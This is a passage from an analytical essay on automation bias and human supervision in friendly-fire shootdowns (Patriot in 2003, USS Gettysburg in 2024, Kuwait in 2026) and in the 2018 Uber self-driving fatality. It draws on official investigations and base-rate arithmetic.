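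Semi-automatic mode also might not have saved the Tornado. The inquiry used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was cut off from headquarters, and it reported that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at a misidentified track.

In Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane*, Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued instead that the Patriot crew had fired at a false target produced by radar interference and that the missile then homed in on the Tornado. The British investigators' account is better supported, because they had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and the crew's testimony, and they found that the Tornado's own flight path met the criteria. Postol's explanation fits the other shootdown much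 better.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check so that they could take a second look at each target. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. But if the computer was already tracking something it had classified as a missile, an order to ready the launcher would also cause it to fire.

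On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the events, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion command post labelled the track as one. Seconds later a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

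The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command described the order differently. In the passages quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery "to launch status", which suggests they meant to shoot. Hawley's version seems more likely, since his team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system, but the public summary is too brief to rule out Central Command's. If Hawley is right, semi-automatic mode would probably have made a difference, because someone would still have had to approve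 the shot after the launchers were ready.

There was no Iraqi missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker searched for the supposed ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, worked out how such a track could arise. A radar measures distance by timing an echo:

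distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

When two similar radars follow the same aircraft, one may pick up an echo of the other's pulse and treat it as its own. If that echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the true one, the radar places a second target roughly 15 km beyond the aircraft. Because the radar is pointing upwards, the false target is also higher. It moves as the aircraft moves, and for certain altitudes and distances between the radars, its height, speed and rate of descent match those of a short-range ballistic missile. This would reconcile Hawley's statement that the track was false with Central Command's statement that the crews mistook an aircraft for a missile. The second battery's report would then have added little confirmation, since the same aircraft could have produced false targets on both radars as each picked up echoes of the other's pulses.

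Robert Riggs, a television reporter who investigated the system, found that such tracks had appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). In a news report kept in the AI Incident Database, he describes targets that did not exist and friendly aircraft that appeared as ballistic missiles, though the system sometimes corrected itself. Soldiers tried to check the tracks by calling other batteries on faulty mobile phones.

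An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later announced that nobody would face discipline. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, barred them from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile usually arrives before a battery can get permission, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from the war. Iraq launched no more missiles at targets that Patriot was defending.

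### Rare missiles among thousands of aircraft

The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, eight of them confirmed successes and the ninth a probable one. In the same period coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. That is over 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With such a ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms:

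share of alarms that are real = missiles detected ÷ (missiles detected + friendly flights × error rate)

The table uses the Board's counts and assumes that Patriot detects all nine missiles. The error rates are invented.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
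| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

A system that classifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly would still be wrong in four out of five alarms. An operator who knows only the accuracy figure would be inclined to trust the system, even though any given alarm is probably false.

The true error rate is unknown. Patriot crews shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US units that Hawley counted. In *Machine Failing*, Ding puts the share at 25 per cent by including an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. If false tracks appeared hundreds of times, then crews, or the software correcting itself, must have rejected nearly all of them. Inquiries examine the two shootdowns, so they provide little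 evidence of how often an operator's doubts prevented another.

The Board made the same argument about the 60 deployed batteries. Together they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so a failure that was very unlikely each time could still be expected to happen during the war. For the same reason, the Board criticised the encrypted IFF, which had performed "very poorly" in Iraq and in many earlier exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

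Crews could not solve the problem by ignoring doubtful alarms, because one missed missile can kill many more people than a mistaken shot at a fighter. In February 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. It may therefore be right to fire even when an alarm is much more likely to be false than real. How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. If an enemy fires 50 missiles at once while only 20 friendly aircraft are nearby, and the system mistakes 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft for a missile, the expected number of false alarms is 0.02 and practically every alarm is real. Crews would have good reason to trust the system in that battle, even though the same software with the same settings warranted suspicion in the Iraq war of 2003.

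### The crews

Hawley's investigation began in 2004 with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation".

Both crews noticed the alarm and responded quickly, but they didn't understand the situation well enough to doubt it. Inattention therefore explains only part of what happened, because neither crew missed a signal in the way vigilance researchers study. Hawley thinks that in Vane's minute of panic, people are trying to rebuild their understanding of the situation after hours of watching a machine do the work.

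He blames the Army for much of this. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and crew training never covered it. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the errors, and no one tested whether they could. After 1991 the Army shortened training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Instructors graded crews on set routines, which the Army's own board of inquiry dismissed as "rote drills". The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

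US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons but never clearly defined the term. Hawley's remark about a "warm body" at the console refers to this requirement. Both crews met it, since trained soldiers were at their posts and followed their instructions.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts propose a stricter test. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choices. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these conditions. Nobody had taught them about the misclassification fault, they could not see the wider air picture, and they had between ten seconds and a minute to question a symbol they had been trained to believe. Bode and Watts conclude that automation has left air defence operators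 with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

Hawley had a stake in this argument because he had warned the Army in 1992 and been ignored. But his warning predates the 2003 incidents, so he can't fairly be accused of hindsight, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. He also criticises his own profession, because Army human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot for 20 years but concentrated on controls and displays while the operator's job changed. He claims only that researchers can predict which kinds of error will occur, not when or how often.

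### Three theories of the accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for failures he thought inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Hawley applies the term to both shootdowns, but it fits the F/A-18 shootdown better. Radar interference, launchers on standby, automatic mode and an ambiguous order were each harmless alone. One of them, a safety measure introduced less than two weeks earlier, helped to cause the accident, as Perrow would expect of precautions that make a system more complicated.

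Even so, "inevitable" is too strong. If false tracks had appeared hundreds of times, the Army had grounds to expect another. The defence analyst John Pike told MIT Technology Review that the Army had failed to anticipate conflicts between neighbouring batteries because it used them in combat in ways it had not practised in peacetime. More realistic exercises could have revealed the problem. The loss of the Tornado fits Perrow's theory poorly, because the misclassification fault and the unreliable IFF were both known, and a missing set of codes is easy to understand.

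Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organisations, and their examples include nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Staff in these organisations look for small errors, defer to experienced people and stay wary when things are going well. Patriot crews were trained to be almost the opposite of wary, and Hawley says that their units did not meet the high-reliability standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

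Ding doubts that better operators would have helped much, because the faulty IFF left them with too little time and information to overrule the computer. The British inquiry's findings are evidence against this in the Tornado's case. The inquiry thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, and that the computer would probably have corrected itself if the crew had delayed firing. A more sceptical crew might well have waited, though waiting could have killed them if the threat had been real. Ding's argument is also stronger if the crew had ten seconds rather than a minute.

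Ding's own theory, which he also applies to Aegis, is that crews try the software too late to change its basic design. In 1985 Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, won a contract to modernise the software, and it worked in the same order, known as the "waterfall" method. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. His tests exposed the problem, but the Army had already spent the money and put the panel into service.

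This theory best explains why known faults remained. The Dhahran disaster supports it too. A timing error grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system running for so long. If they had been in closer contact with the soldiers, they would have learned that crews did.

But Raytheon's way of writing software cannot explain why communications equipment was still in transit, or why a British aircraft's power supply had a fault. The Army also did not need new software to warn crews about a fault that its own tests had found. For the Tornado, the evidence points first to an organisation that knew about weaknesses and neither fixed them nor told the people who had to work around them. Ding's theory explains why fixing them was hard. For the F/A-18, Perrow's account of unplanned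 interactions covers a possibility that the other two theories miss, which is that everyone involved could have done their own job correctly and the launcher would still have fired.

### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's system on Vincennes. Both can identify a target and fire without human action, but the Army and Navy use them differently. Aegis crews can switch on automatic functions separately, for example to identify aircraft in one area or to remove false tracks caused by weather. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment may fail. The Army relied on much smaller crews and told them to trust the computer.

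Kahn and colleagues use the contrast to show how an organisation's rules and training can encourage or discourage automation bias. But it rests on very few accidents in different kinds of battle, and it does not show which service made fewer errors per engagement. The Navy's scepticism also had limits. Under the same manual, crews who were short of time and could not get a correct IFF reply had to assume that the contact was an enemy, a rule that would have required them to treat the Tornado as an enemy.

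The Navy also lets Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles at very close range, fire by itself because there is almost no time for a person to approve each shot. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell, and some of the rounds killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima. During the 1991 Silkworm missile attack on USS Missouri, the battleship released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though the crew ejected safely. As with Patriot, the gun operated according to its rules but hit the wrong thing. Its short range limits the number of friendly ships and aircraft it can endanger,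 so automatic fire is easier to justify for Phalanx than for a missile that can reach an aircraft many kilometres away.

### Changes after 2003

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, sharing more data between air defence systems and giving Patriot operators more control. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed satellite radio links to higher headquarters, better software for identifying aircraft and revised tactics. The RAF's commander asked for a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures would have addressed one cause of the Tornado's loss without any change to Patriot.

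The Army also tried a larger team, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage an engagement. It added a fire coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers, to the battalion command post. In 2006 soldiers tested the centre together with new software. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers had not reached the required standard before the test began, so the results cannot establish how good the new equipment was. They do indicate that better software and a larger team were not enough without better training.

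By 2017 Patriot crews were practising for incidents like those of 2003, and instructors were teaching them to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system can be wrong. But training was not much longer than before, soldiers still left the crews before they became expert, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

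Despite his criticism, Hawley does not want to remove the automatic mode. Many ballistic missiles arriving together will overwhelm operators who insist on approving each shot or who intervene too often because they distrust the computer. The Board agreed that Patriot's automatic design suited heavy missile attacks but thought it poorly suited to the conditions of 2003.

Iran's attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 was closer to the kind of battle the Patriot was designed for. Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at the base, and American and Qatari Patriot crews intercepted nearly all of them. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the largest single Patriot engagement in American history and said the crews had about two minutes to succeed or fail. Qatar had closed its airspace beforehand, so the system had few friendly aircraft to mistake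 for missiles.

Commanders cannot always keep other aircraft out of the area. The Board expected future wars to be harder than the one in Iraq, with Patriot crews fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. Crews would then need to let the system fire automatically at missiles while taking more time to judge aircraft themselves. To apply the right procedure, they would depend on the computer to tell missiles from aircraft, which it failed to do in 2003.

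## Friendly fire in the Red Sea, 2024, and over Kuwait, 2026

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All eight people aboard the lost aircraft survived. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer classified friendly aircraft as missiles, but on Gettysburg the jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", the crew decided they were missiles, and the captain chose to fire.

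Gettysburg used Aegis, the same air defence system as Vincennes, and coordinated air defence for the group of warships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The Navy released a 152-page investigation of the shootdown in December 2025 but blacked out many passages.

### How a warship recognises its own aircraft

In addition to IFF, friendly ships and aircraft use Link 16, a radio data network on which each broadcasts its position and identity. Another system, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks.

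Gettysburg had trouble with all of these. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, sailors describe an IFF system that sometimes showed old replies, failed to show encrypted ones, or did not match replies to the shared tracks. Link 16 had cut out repeatedly in the weeks before. A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships across the fleet.

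The sailors on duty that night did not know that IFF had stopped working, so they misjudged what a missing reply meant. IFF can show that an aircraft is friendly, but it cannot show that one is hostile, because a missile and a friendly jet whose reply gets lost are both silent. The arithmetic of Patriot's false alarms applies here too, with missed replies in place of wrong classifications:

share of silent contacts that are missiles = missiles ÷ (missiles + friendly aircraft × chance of a missed reply)

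The figures in the table are invented. They assume that one missile is approaching the ship.

| Situation | Friendly jets in the air | Replies missed | Share of silent contacts that are missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF is working | 3 | 1 in 50 | 94% |
| IFF is down | 3 | All | 25% |
| All friendly jets have landed | 0 | None to miss | 100% |

When IFF is down, a contact's silence doesn't help identify it, and three of the four silent contacts are friendly. A crew that thinks IFF is working would be nearly certain that each one is a missile. Gettysburg's crew believed that IFF was working and that its own jets had landed, and a crew that believed both would have no doubt left.

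### The night of 21 December

At around 17:00 GMT, the Truman group launched its first strike on the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that had been attacking ships for about a year. Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence, but its officers had not helped to plan the strike. Investigators found that the ship's watch team did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The team therefore had no reliable schedule to compare with the contacts on its screens.

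Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, according to a timeline that Marine Corps Times drew from the investigation. During that time, the crew could not use it to track which aircraft were where. The network was working again more than two hours before the shootdown, so the outage alone cannot explain the mistake. But investigators also listed a problem with the identity and position messages that aircraft send over Link 16, so the crew may still have been missing some of them.

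The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who said at the time that the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors with concerns about it. After that change, even a crew that knew the original plan would have been wrong about which jets were still flying and why.

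When the jets started to return, Gettysburg's watch team was changing shifts, a time when information is often lost. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and did not restore it until shortly before the missile launches. As a result, the crew saw less of each jet's flight path and had less to judge it by. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead that could have provided a separate view, also had a radar fault. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the crew came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two Super Hornets then appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for more cruise missiles.

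Gettysburg fired at the first jet at 23:25, as it was coming in to land after refuelling other aircraft. Its pilot and weapons officer saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile coming and used their afterburners to outrun it. It passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

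Others in the strike group had already begun to see the mistake. At 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, where a cruise missile had supposedly been. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered the ship to hold fire but didn't for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

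Investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented the second shot. This would have been difficult, because he had only about a minute after the first launch to learn of the error and get an order through to Gettysburg. The rest of the delay harmed nobody only because Gettysburg's crew did not fire at the third jet. If they had kept shooting, the group could have lost several more aircraft in five minutes.

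### Why the captain's authority was no safeguard

Hodges was a human in the loop with full authority to refuse, but he relied on the same faulty displays and mistaken team as everyone else in the room. A person's approval adds protection only if that person can find out something that the system and its operators have missed. Hodges might have discovered the mistake by calling Truman to ask which jets were still airborne. The investigators concluded that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

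They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The lawyer's blue tracks support this, since someone in the group could see the correct identity when Gettysburg fired. But the information was spread over several ships and aircraft, and the people who had it did not know that Hodges lacked it, or did not tell him in time.

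The Navy expects sailors to give "forceful backup", which means challenging a colleague or senior officer who seems to be making a mistake. The investigators found too little of it on Gettysburg. On Vincennes, an officer did tell the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. On either ship, someone junior would have needed the confidence to contradict the captain during an attack. This is harder when everyone in the room believes the equipment works and their own jets are safely aboard the carrier.

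Investigators blamed part of the problem on too little training. The strike group had planned to practise together at sea for ten days before the deployment, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two. Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. A strike group official told investigators that the crews never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The investigators also thought that physical and psychological factors might have impaired the watch team's understanding, and Business Insider reports that these may have included fatigue.

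The Navy criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The equipment did not mark the jets as friendly, and the crew did not ask whether it could. This is an error of omission caused by automation bias. Unlike the Patriot crews, the ship's crew had no computer classifying the contacts as missiles and reached that conclusion themselves.

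*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, although the investigators counted both among the ship's deficiencies. Navy officials also told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. The summary makes the shootdown look more like a purely human failure than it was. Hodges could have asked more questions, but the Navy had sent him into combat with equipment it knew was unreliable. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, admitted that he had failed to assess how these risks added up.

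Breaking Defense found this investigation the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together. The Navy removed the names of those responsible, any punishments, and many of the conclusions. It had replaced Hodges in January 2025, but a senior officer told reporters that he felt no obligation to publish the results of the disciplinary process. Press accounts of the report also omit two facts that matter for judging the supervision: how long Hodges had between first hearing of each contact and firing, and which of Aegis's automatic functions were switched on.

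### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The F-15Es were shot down just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. US Central Command (CENTCOM), in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that Kuwaiti air defences had hit them by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. Because the attack included aircraft, a fast jet on a Kuwaiti screen that morning could well have been an enemy.

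The pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the three American jets, according to Wall Street Journal sources who knew of the initial incident reports and whose account appears in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and one source described the Kuwaiti forces as already on edge when their radar detected the jets. Many people had assumed that a missile battery on the ground fired. Laird's opinion piece *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* treats the incident as a structural problem in air defence and describes operators who mistook the jets for Iranian threats on a cluttered radar picture.

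The two accounts do not strictly conflict, because a country's air defences can include fighters as well as missile batteries. Some physical evidence also supports the Journal's version. Specialists who examined images of the incident concluded that a missile from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had hit at least one of the F-15Es, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). Their conclusion does not explain the loss of the other two, and CENTCOM declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved.

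No later official finding has settled the question. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still relies on CENTCOM's March statement. The US Defense Department's inspector general reported on equipment losses in September, but only for April to June. First statements about such incidents can be wrong or incomplete. After the Gettysburg shootdown, CENTCOM said the jet had just flown off the carrier, according to Fortune (2024), but it was returning. The first announcement also left out the second jet, which was nearly lost too.

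Who fired on the jets affects what the incident shows about human control. A fighter pilot has to choose a target and release each missile, so in the Journal's version a person would have made those decisions manually. A ground battery might have been in an automatic mode, or its computer might have labelled the jets as threats before anyone approved the shots. Even if the pilot fired, a controller on the ground may have told him that the jets were Iranian. To check, he would have had to get close enough to see them or rely on his own IFF equipment, and neither government has said whether that equipment was working.

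### The cost of leaving the decision to people

People made the decisions to fire aboard Gettysburg and, if the Journal is right, over Kuwait. Tiredness, a change of shift, and fear after a deadly attack seem to have contributed to their mistakes, and none of these affects computers. Critics of automatic weapons point out that a machine can repeat an error many times before anyone stops it, but people can repeat errors too. The officers on Gettysburg made the same mistake with two jets in about a minute, and a single Kuwaiti pilot may have made it with three.

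Manual control also did not give anyone more time to correct the error. It can add time if the person who must approve a shot waits for better information. Hodges could have spared both jets by waiting, but, like the Patriot crews, he faced the risk that the contact was a real missile.

These cases do not show that an automatic system would have done better. With IFF down, Aegis would also have lacked the replies that marked the jets as friendly. As on Vincennes, the outcome would have depended on its rule for unidentified contacts. If the rule was to shoot at anything fast that approached the carrier without replying, both jets would have been in the same danger, and perhaps the third as well. Why Gettysburg held fire on the third jet is not public. If someone on the crew recognised it, human judgement prevented another loss as well as causing the first.

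### Whether better automatic identification would have helped

The case for more automation is stronger for identification than for firing. As TWZ notes, working IFF would have identified the Super Hornets correctly. The crew would then have had no reason to shoot. The Navy has since been correcting the software on its other ships and starting 15 training initiatives. If the software fix works, it will help every crew, while training has to be repeated whenever sailors move to new posts.

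But automatic identification gets much of its information from IFF and data links, so it can fail just when the crew needs it. Combining several sources in software helps only if they do not fail together. Suppose that two methods of identification each miss a friendly aircraft 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, both methods fail together 1 per cent of the time. If a shared fault, such as bad software, also disables both of them 5 per cent of the time, the total is much higher:

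chance that both fail = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ 0.06

The shared fault makes a double failure six times as likely, and adding a captain who checks the same display does little to reduce that risk. A useful check would draw on a different source of information, such as a camera, a radar that can tell a jet from a missile by its shape, or a count of aircraft leaving and returning to the carrier. Such a count could have contradicted the belief that everyone was back aboard, though someone would still have had to send it to Gettysburg by radio or data link.

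Automation could more simply monitor the IFF equipment and warn the crew when it stops receiving replies. This would follow Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should "fail obviously." The warning would not have identified the jets, but it would have revealed a fault that neither the captain nor his team could see. They would have known that a missing reply was not evidence that a jet was hostile, and they would have had a reason to call the carrier before firing.

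It is harder to tell whether better identification would have helped over Kuwait. The Americans and Kuwaitis would have needed compatible IFF equipment with matching codes, and perhaps a shared data network. Neither government has published whether they had these that morning or whether anything failed. A former US Air Force pilot called the incident "perplexing", because allied pilots train in procedures meant to prevent it. If the equipment worked and the pilot did not use it, he might not have used another automatic aid either.

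### Missing rates

No public figures compare the rate of friendly fire with and without automation, and the few proportions available do not show whether automation changes that rate. Friendly forces destroyed three of the four F-15Es that the Congressional Research Service lists as destroyed in the war with Iran. That proportion depends as much on how seldom Iran shot one down as on how often allies made mistakes. The Truman group destroyed four Houthi weapons on the night of 21 December and fired at two of its own jets, but that night is known only because it went badly. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, and most of those attempts did not lead to a known attack on a friendly aircraft.

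A fair comparison would require the number of friendly aircraft that crews had to identify, under similar conditions, with and without automatic help. It would also have to include mistakes that destroyed no aircraft, such as the missile that narrowly missed the second Super Hornet. Another occurred in February 2024, when a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but a technical fault in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching it, according to Business Insider.

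The most recent case is still under investigation. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The finding is preliminary, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), and CENTCOM has not made clear whether a weapon hit the jet. The Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace the term "friendly fire", according to an Associated Press story carried as 95.5 WSB's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Researchers compiling a rate of such incidents will have to search for both terms.

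## Cars that drive while a person watches the road

Unlike air defence crews, who often have to judge a contact they cannot see, people who supervise a partly automated car can usually see the danger through the windscreen, often for several seconds. Some have still driven into pedestrians, lorries and stationary cars that were in plain view.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and notice anything the car misses. At level 3, the car monitors the road under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over when alerted. A level 2 driver is therefore on the loop, while a level 3 driver is out of it until the car alerts them.

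*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) quotes official US guidance that a very good level 2 system and a level 3 system "may appear to be the same" to an average driver. A better level 2 system also makes fewer mistakes that would remind the driver to watch it.

### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving equipment killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the equipment to eventually drive unsupervised, but during testing an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental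 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a lit road. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
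| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software rarely kept enough history to detect that she was moving and never identified that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company's test operators met them routinely.

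The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second whenever it would have to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared. The engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and the delay gave the software time to check whether the danger was real and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

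An in-car camera showed that the operator looked down towards her phone six seconds before impact and kept looking there for five seconds. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time on public roads looking down. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The lower figure counts from the moment the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and subtracts about two seconds for stopping. This is cautious, because a car covers less ground while it is braking. The car was then 74 metres away and needed about 22 metres to stop:

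time to notice and react = (74 m − 22 m) ÷ 20 m/s = 2.6 seconds

The operator had about one second left when she looked up.

### Why nobody was watching

When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It had installed a tablet that made recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it. She also had nobody beside her to spot a hazard or object if she used a phone.

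The NTSB attributes the operator's behaviour to automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it seldom fails. She had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She wasn't trying to watch the road, so this was not the vigilance decrement that Mackworth studied, in which people try to watch but gradually miss more.

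The problem went beyond one employee who broke the rules. Uber had caught 18 other operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings. Other test drivers have taken the job more seriously. Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 of them, according to Mukherjee and colleagues, and found that they learned to expect the software's mistakes and often braked or took over early. These drivers show that active supervision is possible, though their corrections can also hide faults from the engineers.

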